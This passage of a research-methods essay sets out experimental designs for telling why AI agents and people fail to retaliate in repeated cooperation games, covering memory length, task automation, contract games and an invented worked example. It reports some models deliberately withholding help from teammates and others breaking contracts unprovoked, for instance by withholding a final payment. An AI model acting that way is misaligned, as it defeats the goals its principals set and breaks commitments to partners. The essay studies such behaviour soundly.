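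Steering might also help identify rational forbearance. Sun and Zhang found that a model's own altruism and its expectation of altruism from others correspond to partly different directions in its activations, so an experimenter could make a passive model more pessimistic about its partner without directly making it less forgiving. If the model had been holding back because it expected the partner to resume cooperating, it should now retaliate. If it doesn't, the explanation could still be right, because steering a belief may barely affect the move. When Sobotka and colleagues steered models' estimates of an opponent's strategy, the models' choices moved closer to the intended ones in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

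## Changing how much of the past an agent can use

An agent can't respond to a defection it has no record of. If a passive cooperator starts to retaliate once an experimenter shows it more of the past, it probably failed to retaliate before because it lacked information, not because it was unwilling.

Psychologists can limit how much of the past a person can use by occupying their memory with a second task. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play the repeated game either continuously or with a turn at the card game Memory after every round. Without interruptions, most students used strategies like Pavlov, which depends on both players' last moves. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but sometimes overlooks a defection. With interruptions, more students used generous tit-for-tat.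 Students who kept using complex Pavlovian strategies did better in the prisoner's dilemma and worse at Memory, which suggests that the two games competed for the same limited memory.

Having less spare memory doesn't necessarily make a player retaliate less. Against a player scripted to always defect, plain Pavlov cooperates in every second round, because it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, even if both defected. A generous tit-for-tat that overlooks a third of defections would cooperate in only about a third of rounds. A student who switched from Pavlov to generous tit-for-tat under memory pressure would therefore have become harder to exploit.

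*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports that people used strategies less well when a second task made them keep updating their working memory, but not when it only made them hold information there. This makes sense because the record of play in a repeated game changes every round.

### Distraction and badly aimed punishment

Distraction also affects punishment. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) analysed the choices of 206 people who played one round with each of 20 computer-controlled partners, shown as photographs. Ten partners cooperated and ten defected. After each round, the player could spend up to 9 cents on punishment, and each cent took 10 cents from the partner. About half the players also had to identify piano tones throughout the game by pressing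 one of three keys.

To separate punishment for defecting from a general tendency to punish, the researchers assume that nobody has a specific reason to punish a partner after mutual cooperation. The punishment rate in those rounds, *b*, therefore measures the general tendency. When the player cooperated and the partner defected, the player punishes because of the defection with probability *m*, which they call moral punishment, and otherwise still punishes with probability *b*. The observed rate after such a defection is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*, which gives

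*m* = (observed rate − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

The numerator of *m* is the player's rate of punishment after one-sided defection minus the rate after mutual cooperation. Suppose a player punishes after 40% of one-sided defections and after 10% of rounds of mutual cooperation, so that *m* is 0.3/0.9, or 33%. If distraction raises the second rate to 20%, *m* falls to 25%, even though the player still punishes 40% of one-sided defections.

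In the experiment, distracted players cooperated less, showed less moral punishment and had a stronger general tendency to punish. All three effects were statistically significant but very small (*w* = 0.05, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small). Players who had defected themselves didn't significantly change their punishment of defectors or cooperators, and people who punished spent about as much as before.

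Forgetting can't explain these results, because players met each partner only once and saw the partner's move just before deciding whether to punish. Distracted players may have missed the move, or seen it but lacked the attention to choose a fitting response. The researchers favour a third explanation, that people need to deliberate before they give up money to punish someone. If so, the distraction also affected willingness, and adding a second task doesn't test capability alone.

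An earlier experiment makes it less likely that players missed the move. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016), students played once with each of 40 partners, half of whom cheated, and then took a surprise memory test. For each face, they said whether they had played with that person and, if so, whether the person had cheated. The researchers used a similar model to separate memory from guessing. One group of 112 students had no second task, while groups of 96 and 101 identified tones as they played.

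Memory for who had cheated didn't differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.154, *w* = 0.02). In a separate check, the tones were demanding enough to make students clearly worse at remembering sequences of digits and positions. The three groups took part at different times, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Still, distracted people can apparently notice a defection and attribute it to the right person, which suggests that the trouble in the 2021 experiment came later, when players decided whom to punish.

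### Showing people fewer rounds

A second task takes up attention as well as memory. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, avoided this problem by changing only what players saw. Their 368 students played 150 rounds in groups of eight, with new random pairs each round. The screen showed each student the last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 rounds played with the current partner. Partners were anonymous, so students couldn't fill in the rest from memory.

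Cooperation fell to about 10% when people could see no history. They couldn't direct retaliation at anyone in particular, and most of them defected against everyone rather than becoming passive cooperators. Cooperation was highest with two visible rounds, at about 60%, and significantly lower with four.

Ma and colleagues found that students gave more weight to a partner's defections than to its cooperation. Students also returned to cooperating more readily when they could see only one round, a defection, than when they could see a longer run of nothing but defections. As in the noisy games, a longer run gives even a forgiving player more reason to withdraw, so this difference need not mean that the students held grudges.

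### From two visible rounds to eighty

An experimenter can vary the visible history much more with language models. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with 0 to 80 past rounds in the prompt. Each model played copies of itself and was instructed to maximise its long-run total, with a stated 99% chance of another round.

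The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, plus 2 points for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher. Claiming 5 counts as cooperating.

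A longer history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds when it saw two past rounds, 36.2% when it saw five, and 20.6% when it saw 80. Five of the other six models nearly always cooperated in that game whenever they saw at least one past round. The size of the drop varied widely across the 18 cases. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 92.7% to 7.3%, while Mistral 7B's fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

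Agents usually cooperated more when they could see a few past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated in at least 99% of rounds when they saw one past round, compared with 3% to 82% when they saw none. By contrast, *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports that even a minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation for Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulation where agents move around and play with their neighbours.

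Liu and colleagues didn't test any agent against a scripted defector, but some of their mixed groups come close to such a test. In the public goods game, they grouped one copy of GPT-OSS-20B that saw two past rounds with two copies that saw 80. The long-memory copies contributed in only 5% of rounds. The short-memory copy contributed in 38%, compared with 47% in groups where all three copies saw two rounds. It therefore reduced its contributions very little when its partners hardly ever contributed.

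The three copies had identical weights, so the short-memory copy wasn't a more forgiving model. It could see that its partners had recently kept their points, but not how long they had been doing so, so another try at cooperation may have looked worthwhile. Gemma 3 12B reasoned similarly in the trust game. With two rounds visible, it went back to cooperating, hoping to break a run of defections. With 80 visible, it wrote that its opponent consistently defected and that it saw no reason to change course.

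### The same length with a different past

A prompt with 80 rounds differs from one with two in both length and content. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds and did the following before each move:

1. They kept the most recent rounds as the agents had actually played them.
2. They replaced all the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points.
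3. They gave the model this altered history and recorded its move, which became part of the real record.

The table compares cooperation rates when the model saw two real rounds, 80 real rounds, or 78 invented rounds followed by two real ones.

| Model | 2 real | 80 real | 78 invented + 2 real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
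| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

This control tests whether the models defected because long, out-of-distribution prompts confused them. If a long prompt were enough to cause defection, cooperation would have stayed low in the last column. It recovered, so the models were responding to the content of the history.

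But cooperation in the last column is also higher than with two real rounds alone, so the invented rounds did more than cancel the effect of a long memory. They gave the model 78 pieces of false evidence that its partner was reliable. The experiment therefore changes the model's beliefs about its partner, which could mask an effect of length. The gains also reinforce themselves, because when both copies cooperate more, the two real rounds contain more cooperation too. Asking for a single move in response to a fixed history would remove this feedback.

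A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, is a fairer comparison because both histories are the same length and consist mostly of invented rounds. One shows only mutual cooperation, while the other mixes rounds of full cooperation and full defection in proportions based on the agents' own play. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated nearly every time in both conditions. Defections in the record therefore lowered cooperation for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B.

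### Did fine-tuning change a disposition or teach an answer?

As the history grew, the models' written reasoning contained fewer words about cooperation, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. Liu and colleagues suspected that the models had stopped thinking ahead. To test this, they collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game, kept passages that focused on long-term consequences, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 of them.

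With 80 rounds visible, Mistral 7B's cooperation rose to at least 95% in all four games, an increase of 14.7 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma, 49.6 in the public goods game, 65.2 in the trust game and 79.3 in the traveler's dilemma. Because the history in the prompt was as long as before, this experiment concerns how an agent values its options, the last link between a defection and a reply.

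The training may also have taught the model to give the same answer every time. The researchers didn't select passages by the move they led to, but 98% of the passages ended in cooperation. The cooperative move in the public goods game was called A0, and the prompts printed in the paper use the same label for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. A model that always wrote "A0" would have done perfectly in all three games.

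The traveler's dilemma rules out that explanation, because in that game A0 is the lowest claim and A3 is the cooperative move. The fine-tuned model mostly chose A3, although at some history lengths between an eighth and a quarter of the runs collapsed into defection. So it learned something more general than a label, which could be either thinking ahead or picking whichever move is best for the group.

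This difference matters for retaliation because an agent that thinks ahead should stop cooperating with a scripted defector, while one that always picks the best move for the group would keep cooperating and be exploited. The fine-tuned model's nearly perfect cooperation with copies of itself is consistent with both. The model never played against a scripted defector, so fine-tuning may have produced a model that never retaliates. Training a second model on passages that end in cooperation just as often but don't discuss the future would help show whether the reasoning about the future mattered or only the cooperative answer.

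### Taking away the written reasoning

In the third control, Liu and colleagues told the models to give only their move, with no explanation. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. The largest difference was in the trust game, where Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of rounds without written reasoning and 6.9% with it.

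This control bears on how a model uses its record, since the record itself is available either way. Written reasoning often seems to turn old defections into grounds for new ones. But it isn't necessary for the decline. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell from 96.8% with two rounds visible to 25.3% with 80 when it gave only its move. (GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may have gone on reasoning before it answered.)

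A high cooperation rate without reasoning can also mean that the model isn't responding to the record. At eight of the nine history lengths, Gemma 3 12B without reasoning contributed in 0% of rounds of the public goods game and claimed the maximum in over 99% of rounds of the traveler's dilemma. It seems to have had a default answer for each game. A model whose default is to cooperate might treat a scripted defector like a cooperator, and so look forgiving. If it stops cooperating with the defector once it reasons in writing, it was capable of retaliating but hadn't used the record.

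### Separating knowledge, salience and familiarity

A longer history changes the information an agent has about its partner, what stands out in its input and how familiar that input is. Two defections make up all of a two-round history but only 2.5% of an 80-round one. An agent that relies on averages could overlook them in the longer history, much as Savcı's cooperators were slow to respond to one defector in a team of 48. An agent trained on short games may also never have received such a long input.

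An experimenter who finds that a passive cooperator behaves differently with a longer history therefore needs comparisons that hold the length fixed. Three changes to the prompt could help:

- **Content.** The experimenter shows the agent 80 rounds in which the partner always cooperated, or 80 in which it always defected. If the agent plays the same way after both, it isn't using the record to choose its move.
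- **Salience.** The experimenter adds a line that counts the partner's defections, and in the control condition a line of the same length that counts the rounds played. The count tells the agent nothing it couldn't work out for itself, so if it begins to retaliate, it had been overlooking defections that were in plain view.
- **Length.** The experimenter shows two rounds in which the partner defected, either alone or after 78 clearly labelled rounds between two other players. The extra rounds say nothing about the partner.

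Suppose an agent withdraws when it sees only the two defections, but cooperates when the 78 irrelevant rounds come first. The longer input has stopped it from retaliating, either because it missed the defections among the other rounds or because the length confused it. The experimenter can add the line that counts the partner's defections. If the agent now withdraws, it had missed the defections. If it still cooperates, confusion becomes more likely, and the next step is to train the agent on histories of that length and repeat the test.

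## Automating half of the task

When cooperating takes several steps, an experimenter can carry out some of them for the agent and see whether it still fails at the rest. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used this method to distinguish language models that won't help their partners from models that can't do the work. They studied failures to help, but the same design would suit agents that fail to punish.

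### A game in which sharing is free

Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds as employees of a company. The game contained 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent began with its own set. Every agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. A public directory showed who held each piece.

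An agent earned $10,000 for each completed task it submitted. Sending a piece to another agent earned the sender nothing, but it kept a copy and so lost nothing. A selfish agent would therefore have had no reason either to send a piece or to refuse, but every agent had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks over 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling.

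### Taking over the asking or the sending

With automated requests, the program asked for every missing piece on each agent's behalf in every round. The agents still had to send pieces and submit tasks, and Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall to withholding. With automated sending, the program granted every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. A shortfall in this case suggests a lack of competence. The table gives the group's output as a percentage of the ceiling.

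| Model | No automation | Automated requests | Automated sending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it came close to the maximum when the program sent the pieces. When o3 had to send pieces itself, it did badly even with all the requests made for it. Gemini-2.5-Pro sent pieces reliably and lost a little because it made requests imperfectly. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14.4% even when every request succeeded, so its main problem was competence. Across the eight models tested, all from 2025, general capability did not predict output.

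*CooperBench* (2026) examines transcripts of coding agents working together and traces their failures to gaps in communication, commitment and expectation, partly by having GPT-5 sort the transcripts. But a transcript can show that an agent broke a promise without showing whether it could have kept it. *The Collaboration Gap* checks competence by first having models solve mazes alone. Automated sending provides a similar check within the shared task.

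The remedies partly fit this diagnosis. When Yadav and colleagues paid senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, while GPT-4.1-mini's rose by only 20%. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised GPT-4.1-mini's output by 64%. Hiding the other agents' earnings, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes raised it by 114%, but only to 25 tasks. GPT-5-mini fits the diagnosis less well, because its results in the two automated conditions resemble o3's, but it gained more from the explicit instructions (99%) than from the bonus (75%).

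### Did the requests overwhelm o3-mini?

Without automation, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and reached half the ceiling, which doesn't look like unwillingness. Oddly, output fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests instead. Doing part of an agent's job perfectly shouldn't make the group do worse unless it also changes the rest of the job.

If sending and the other work limited output independently, output without automation should be roughly the product of the two automated results. For six of the eight models, actual output is within ten percentage points of this product. The exceptions are o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which both exceed it by more than that. For o3-mini the product is 0.172 × 0.921, or 15.8%, and actual output is 50.4%. For GPT-5-mini the product is 17.7% and actual output is 38.6%. The product is only a rough guide, because agents submit their own tasks in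 both conditions.

The paper's appendix helps explain the gap. Each cell of this table shows the figure without automation first, then the figure with automated requests.

| Model | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted | Messages per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 94.6% → 76.5% | 95.4% → 60.7% | 4.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% → 65.0% | 95.1% → 70.5% | 10.6 → 21.5 |
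| o3 | 60.1% → 61.7% | 44.6% → 42.6% | 29.0 → 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 108.1% → 95.9% | 99.8% → 96.2% | 3.1 → 3.1 |

(The first column can exceed 100% because agents sometimes sent pieces that nobody had asked for.)

An agent that holds all four pieces and doesn't submit the task loses revenue for itself and the group, and withholds nothing from anyone. The drop in o3-mini's submissions from 95.4% to 60.7% is therefore a competence problem, which it hardly had before. The program sent a request every round until a piece arrived, so each unanswered request led to more requests, and the messages probably crowded out other work. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before but completed half as many tasks. Yadav and colleagues write that technical limitations cannot explain the shortfall in this condition, but they probably explain part of it for these two models.

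The submission rate probably counts a waiting task again in each round, so it may reflect slow submission as well as tasks the agents never submitted. Without automation, GPT-4.1-mini completed about 12 tasks and submitted 11% of its ready ones. If each task were counted once, some 95 ready tasks would be left over, but ten agents can hold only 20 at a time.

The other evidence also distinguishes o3-mini from o3. The agents wrote private notes each round, and 39.3% of o3's notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with 0.1% of o3-mini's. The o3-mini figure was this low even though the model was doing badly, averaging only 27 tasks per run. The sharing bonus raised o3-mini's output by just 20%, while hiding the other agents' earnings and the old notes raised it by 29%. The researchers suggest that hiding this information reduced rivalry, but it also shortened the prompt,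 which would help an overloaded model.

The case that o3 was unwilling is much stronger, since automating requests barely changed its behaviour. Even so, it may have misunderstood the rules. One of its notes was "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." The prompt told agents to "transfer" information and never mentioned that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could have learned this from its own list of pieces, but one that hadn't would think that helping others left it worse off. Stating in the prompt that senders keep a copy would test whether o3 misunderstood.

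Some refusals may also have been retaliation. All ten agents ran on the same model, so an agent that stopped answering may have been responding to partners that had ignored it. Grouping one o3 agent with nine programs that always send would show whether it still withholds when no partner has ignored it.

To test whether requests overwhelm an agent, the experimenter could automate asking and submitting, so that the agent only has to send, and vary the number of requests it receives per turn. An overloaded agent should answer nearly every request when they come one at a time, while an unwilling agent should refuse a similar share whether it gets one request or twenty.

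### Making a promise easier to keep

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) varied the difficulty of the task itself. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol each played the customer or the supplier in an 11-week catering contract, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. In most versions, ingredient prices changed at random, food spoiled and some orders arrived short. The researchers prepared 180 contracts with different odds that an ideal supplier could keep them.

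When their partner kept its side of the contract, the models broke contracts about as often with a 95% chance of being able to comply as with a 55% chance. If they broke contracts because complying was too hard, they should have broken fewer at 95%.

The percentages describe an ideal supplier, so they don't rule out breaches caused by poor planning, which can happen even under an easy contract. Sajja and colleagues had another language model classify the first unprovoked breach in each game from the agent's reasoning and actions. It judged 93.6% of customers' breaches deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'. It attributed 35.6% of suppliers' breaches to planning failures, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash that share was 65.5%. Customers only have to pay on time, so planning is less of a problem for them.

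A change to the prompt gives better evidence that the models were mostly able to comply. When the researchers told the models not to break contracts first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the share of games with a breach fell from 16–90% to 2.8–13.1%.

The experiment also included a scripted defector, which never paid as a customer and never delivered as a supplier. The models stopped keeping their side of the deal in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. That figure means little for suppliers, since a program written to comply whatever happens also "reciprocated" in 100% of its games as a supplier, presumably because it ran out of money for ingredients when nobody paid it.

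The suppliers' losses to the defector are more informative. On average, the program that always tries to comply lost $28.40, Claude Opus 5 lost $19.60, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost $11.40 and GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing. Although Claude Opus 5 has a perfect reciprocation rate as a supplier, it lost more than two-thirds as much as the program, which never chooses to retaliate.

When the program that always complies played the customer, it kept paying a defecting supplier in every game, so the models' withdrawals in that role reflect a choice. The table shows how often customers met their obligations each week.

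| Customer | While a cooperative supplier complies | After a scripted defector breaks the contract | Contrast (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.4% | 22.2% | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.9% | 0.8% | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83.1% | 0.0% | 83.1 |
| Always complies | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Counting whole games would greatly change the result for GPT-5.6-Sol. It broke its contract in 100% of games where the supplier had defected and in 90% of games with a cooperative supplier, a difference of only ten percentage points. With cooperative suppliers, it typically paid on time until the end and then withheld the last payment. The final round should therefore be analyzed separately, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

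In all of this retaliation, the victim of a breach stopped performing its side of the contract. Every contract expressly allowed this, and stopping saved the victim money, so the results don't show whether these models would give up anything to punish a breach.

### Naming the defector or choosing the response

To apply the automation design to retaliation, suppose that three cooperators share the orchard with a scripted defector, and that any agent can give up one apple to fine another agent three. The cooperators don't fine the defector. The experimenter then helps with one half of the task at a time:

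- **The experimenter names the defector.** The agent only has to choose a response and carry it out.
- **The agent names the defector.** It can also answer "nobody". If it names someone, the program imposes the fine and takes one apple from the agent, as usual.

This resembles replacing a learned defection detector, but the experimenter doesn't need access to the agent's network.

If the agent knows that naming a player leads to a fine, naming is a decision to punish, so an unwilling agent may answer "nobody" even when it has identified the defector. The experimenter should also ask the question as a quiz with no consequences. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results across the two versions.

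| Explanation | The experimenter names the defector | The agent names it in a quiz | The agent names it, knowing a fine will follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent willingness | No fine | Correct | "Nobody" |
| Failed detection or attribution | Fines the defector | Wrong, or "nobody" | Wrong, or "nobody" |
| Willing but unable to carry out a fine | No fine, or a bungled one | Correct | Correct |
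| Out-of-distribution confusion | Fines the defector if only its reading of the scene was at fault | Correct if it read the scene properly | Correct if only carrying out the fine was at fault |
| Rational forbearance | No fine unless fining looks worthwhile | Correct | "Nobody" unless fining looks worthwhile |

The unwilling agent and the forbearing one produce the same row of results as long as fining seems to cost more than it gains. Changing the payoffs would distinguish them, for instance by lowering the cost of imposing a fine or making the defector respond to fines.

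The rates can also show how much each link contributes. Let *A* be the probability that the agent identifies the defector, *W* the probability that it then wants to fine the defector, and *E* the probability that it then carries out the fine. Without help, the agent fines the defector with probability *A* × *W* × *E*. Naming the defector for the agent changes this probability to *W* × *E*, and carrying out the fine for it changes it to *A* × *W*.

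Suppose the agent fines the defector in 9% of rounds without help, in 45% when the experimenter names the defector, and in 18% when it only has to name the defector. Then *A* is 9/45, or 0.2, *E* is 9/18, or 0.5, and *W* is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. The agent would therefore be willing to punish in 90% of rounds, although it does so in only 9%.

The calculation assumes that helping with one link leaves the others unchanged, an assumption that seems to have failed for o3-mini. The experimenter can test it by adding a condition that names the defector and offers to impose the fine, so the agent only has to answer yes or no. If the estimates are right, the agent should say yes about 90% of the time. If it does so much less often, the automation has changed more than the experimenter intended.

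Naming the defector can also act as a hint, because an agent that reads "player 3 stripped your tree" may conclude that somebody expects it to react. In other rounds, the experimenter should announce a harmless act in a message of the same form and length, such as "player 3 picked from its own tree", and subtract the rate of fines after these messages from the rate after messages that name a defector. An agent that ignores the name hasn't shown that it is unwilling, since it may not have understood the message. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) treats sending the relevant information and using it correctly as separate requirements.

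When the agent itself has to name the defector among three other players, blind guessing would be right a third of the time. Some rounds should therefore contain no defector, so that the experimenter can also count how often the agent accuses an innocent player.

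## A combined test plan for a cooperator that does not retaliate

None of the eight cases could separate all four explanations for a failure to retaliate. Most changed one thing and held the rest roughly fixed, so which explanations each case could separate depended on what it changed.

Three cases changed the evidence the player received. Risky Pong made the agent's score noisier but kept its policies the same, which isolated the effect of late detection. Showing people their partners' intentions, with the same payoffs and error rate, isolated the effect of doubt about intent. Replacing most of an 80-round history without changing its length ruled out long prompts as the sole cause of defection, but it also gave the models false information about their partners.

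Three other tests changed something besides the evidence of defection. Masking the blocker didn't change the runner's policy and showed that seeing the blocker made the runner fall, but the same mask would hide a theft from a cooperator. Using computer partners in the public goods game kept a player's own returns the same and removed everyone else who could benefit, but players could still contribute out of habit or because they misread the game. Automating half of the task let Yadav and colleagues distinguish o3's withholding from GPT-4.1-mini's incompetence, but the volume of automatic requests probably overloaded o3-mini.

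The last two cases relied mainly on measurement. Affonso compared models' replies to defection with their replies to cooperation, which shows whether a model fails to retaliate but not why. The belief and action probes in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* can show that a model misjudged its opponent, but not why a model that judged its opponent correctly still cooperates.

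The table combines these designs in the orchard, where any agent can give up one apple to fine another agent three apples. Each column assumes that only one cause stops the agent from fining a scripted defector.

| Intervention | Absent willingness | Failed detection or attribution | Out-of-distribution confusion | Rational forbearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announce the defector | No fines | Fines the defector | Fines the defector if it had only misread the scene | No fines |
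| Execute the fine automatically once the agent names a player | Names nobody | Names nobody or the wrong player | Names the defector if it only lacked a learned response | Names nobody |
| Use a familiar-looking defector | No fines | No fines | Fines the defector if strangeness was the problem | No fines |
| Label the act deliberate or an accident | No fines under either label | Fines deliberate acts, spares accidents | No dependable pattern | Fines deliberate acts only if it had held back for fear of punishing an accident |
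| Lengthen the game or make the defector responsive, so that fines pay | No fines | No fines | No dependable change | Fines the defector |
| Instruct or steer the agent to retaliate | Fines the defector, spares others | Fines at random or not at all | Fines at random, or plays badly | Fines the defector, spares others |
| Replace the history with an equally long record of defection | No fines | Fines the defector if the old record hid the thefts | Fines the defector if the new record is closer to its training | Fines only if the record makes fining look worthwhile |

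An unwilling agent never punishes in six of the seven rows, but a failed test also produces no punishment, for instance when the agent ignores the announcement. Only the instruction or steering row can give positive evidence of unwillingness, and a forbearing agent would produce the same result there. A diagnosis of unwillingness therefore requires both selective fines in that row and no fines when fining benefits the agent.

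The table has no separate column for an agent that misreads the payoffs. Such an agent holds back like a forbearing one, but its restraint doesn't change with the true payoffs, so a large change in them should distinguish the two.

### Cheapest tests first

The cheap tests can make the expensive ones unnecessary, so a sensible order is:

1. **Positive controls.** amTFT (for withdrawal) or APC (for fines) takes the tested agent's seat. If the control fails, the experimenter has to fix the game before testing anyone.
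2. **The retaliation contrast.** The tested agent meets the defector and an equally surprising cooperator, and the experimenter analyses early, late and final rounds separately.
3. **Changes to what the agent reads or has to do.** These include announcing the defector, a quiz without consequences and automatic fines.
4. **Changes to the rules.** The experimenter labels accidents, lengthens the game or makes the defector responsive, and makes sure the agent can find out.
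5. **New co-players.** Crossing familiar and strange partners with cooperation and defection means building four of them.
6. **A new history or steering.** Replacing the history requires an agent that reads a record of play. Steering requires access to the network and a search for the right direction.
7. **Retraining.** This takes the most computing and produces a different agent.

The second stage should include a change that ought not to affect the agent's behavior, such as the payoff rescaling that Han and colleagues used. If rescaling moves an agent's contrast by 20 points, a 20-point rise after an announcement is weak evidence that the agent had missed the theft.

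The experimenter should also count unreadable answers separately, because recording them as choices can misclassify a confused agent. Han and colleagues asked a model up to three times and then recorded a defection, with a limit of 2% on such cases. This can make a confused agent look like a retaliator. Teo's software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, which can make a confused agent look like a pacifist.

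Fitting a named strategy to the moves can't replace the tests. When Han and colleagues compared each ten-round record with four simple strategies, including tit-for-tat, several of the strategies often prescribed the same moves.

### How many episodes to run

Suppose an agent fines the defector in 8% of episodes, and the experimenter wants to know whether an announcement raises this to 30%. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates and *p̄* for their average, the standard formula for the number of episodes in each condition is

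*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the test's power). Here *p̄* is 0.19 and *n* is 49.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) used 30 runs per condition for language models playing fixed opponents, one of which always defected. With 30 episodes, the chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 30% is only about 59%. Detecting smaller effects takes many more episodes, such as about 100 per condition to distinguish 8% from 22%.

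Running all seven interventions also creates seven chances of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and no intervention has any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 30%. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by seven keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a difference between 8% and 30% then takes 78 episodes instead of 49.

These figures count independent episodes, not rounds. An agent that misidentifies the thief in round 2 will probably still have the wrong player in round 3, and its own earlier moves are often part of its next input. If ρ is the correlation between rounds of the same episode, *m* rounds carry as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five episodes of 20 rounds give 100 observations, but with ρ at 0.5 they are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

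The simplest remedy is to record one result per episode, such as whether the agent fined the defector within five rounds of the first theft. Another is to calculate the uncertainty from whole games. The study of belief and action probes did this with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling complete games rather than single rounds and checking how much the result varied.

The episodes also have to differ. A frozen agent that makes no random choices will repeat the same episode 49 times if it starts from the same position against the same program.

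### An invented agent with two causes

The agent and its results in this example are invented. The agent shares the orchard with two other cooperators and a scripted defector, and it can read short messages. The experimenter runs 100 episodes per condition and records whether the agent fines the player in question within five rounds of the act.

The positive control is a program that has the same view of the orchard as the tested agent and fines whoever takes its apples. It fines the defector in 96% of episodes and a harmless player in 1%, so a player with this view can detect thefts and fine the thief. The tested agent fines the defector in 8% of episodes and a harmless player in 2%.

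The experimenter then changes two things, separately and together. One is a message that names the thief or, in control episodes, a player who did something harmless. The other is whether fines work. In every condition, the agent reads how often fines in this orchard have stopped a thief, either never or half the time. Suppose fines work half the time, reforming the thief gains the agent two apples a round, and the chance of another round is 7/8. By the sanction inequality, a fine is then worth seven apples to the agent and costs it one.

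| Condition (invented data) | Fines after a theft | Fines after a harmless act | Contrast (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original game | 8% | 2% | 6 |
| Thief named | 30% | 4% | 26 |
| Fines work | 22% | 3% | 19 |
| Thief named and fines work | 84% | 5% | 79 |

Naming the thief adds 20 points to the contrast and making fines work adds 13, but doing both adds 73. An experimenter who tried only one change at a time would leave most of the restraint unexplained and might attribute it to unwillingness. With only 49 episodes per condition, they would also have about an even chance of missing the effect of making fines work on its own.

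The effects of the two changes multiply because every step leading to a fine must succeed. Telling the agent who the thief is raises the contrast about fourfold whether or not fines work, and making fines work raises it about threefold whether or not the agent knows the thief. These ratios suggest that the agent identifies the thief in roughly a quarter of episodes. When it knows who the thief is, its contrast is 26 points if fines are useless and 79 if they work.

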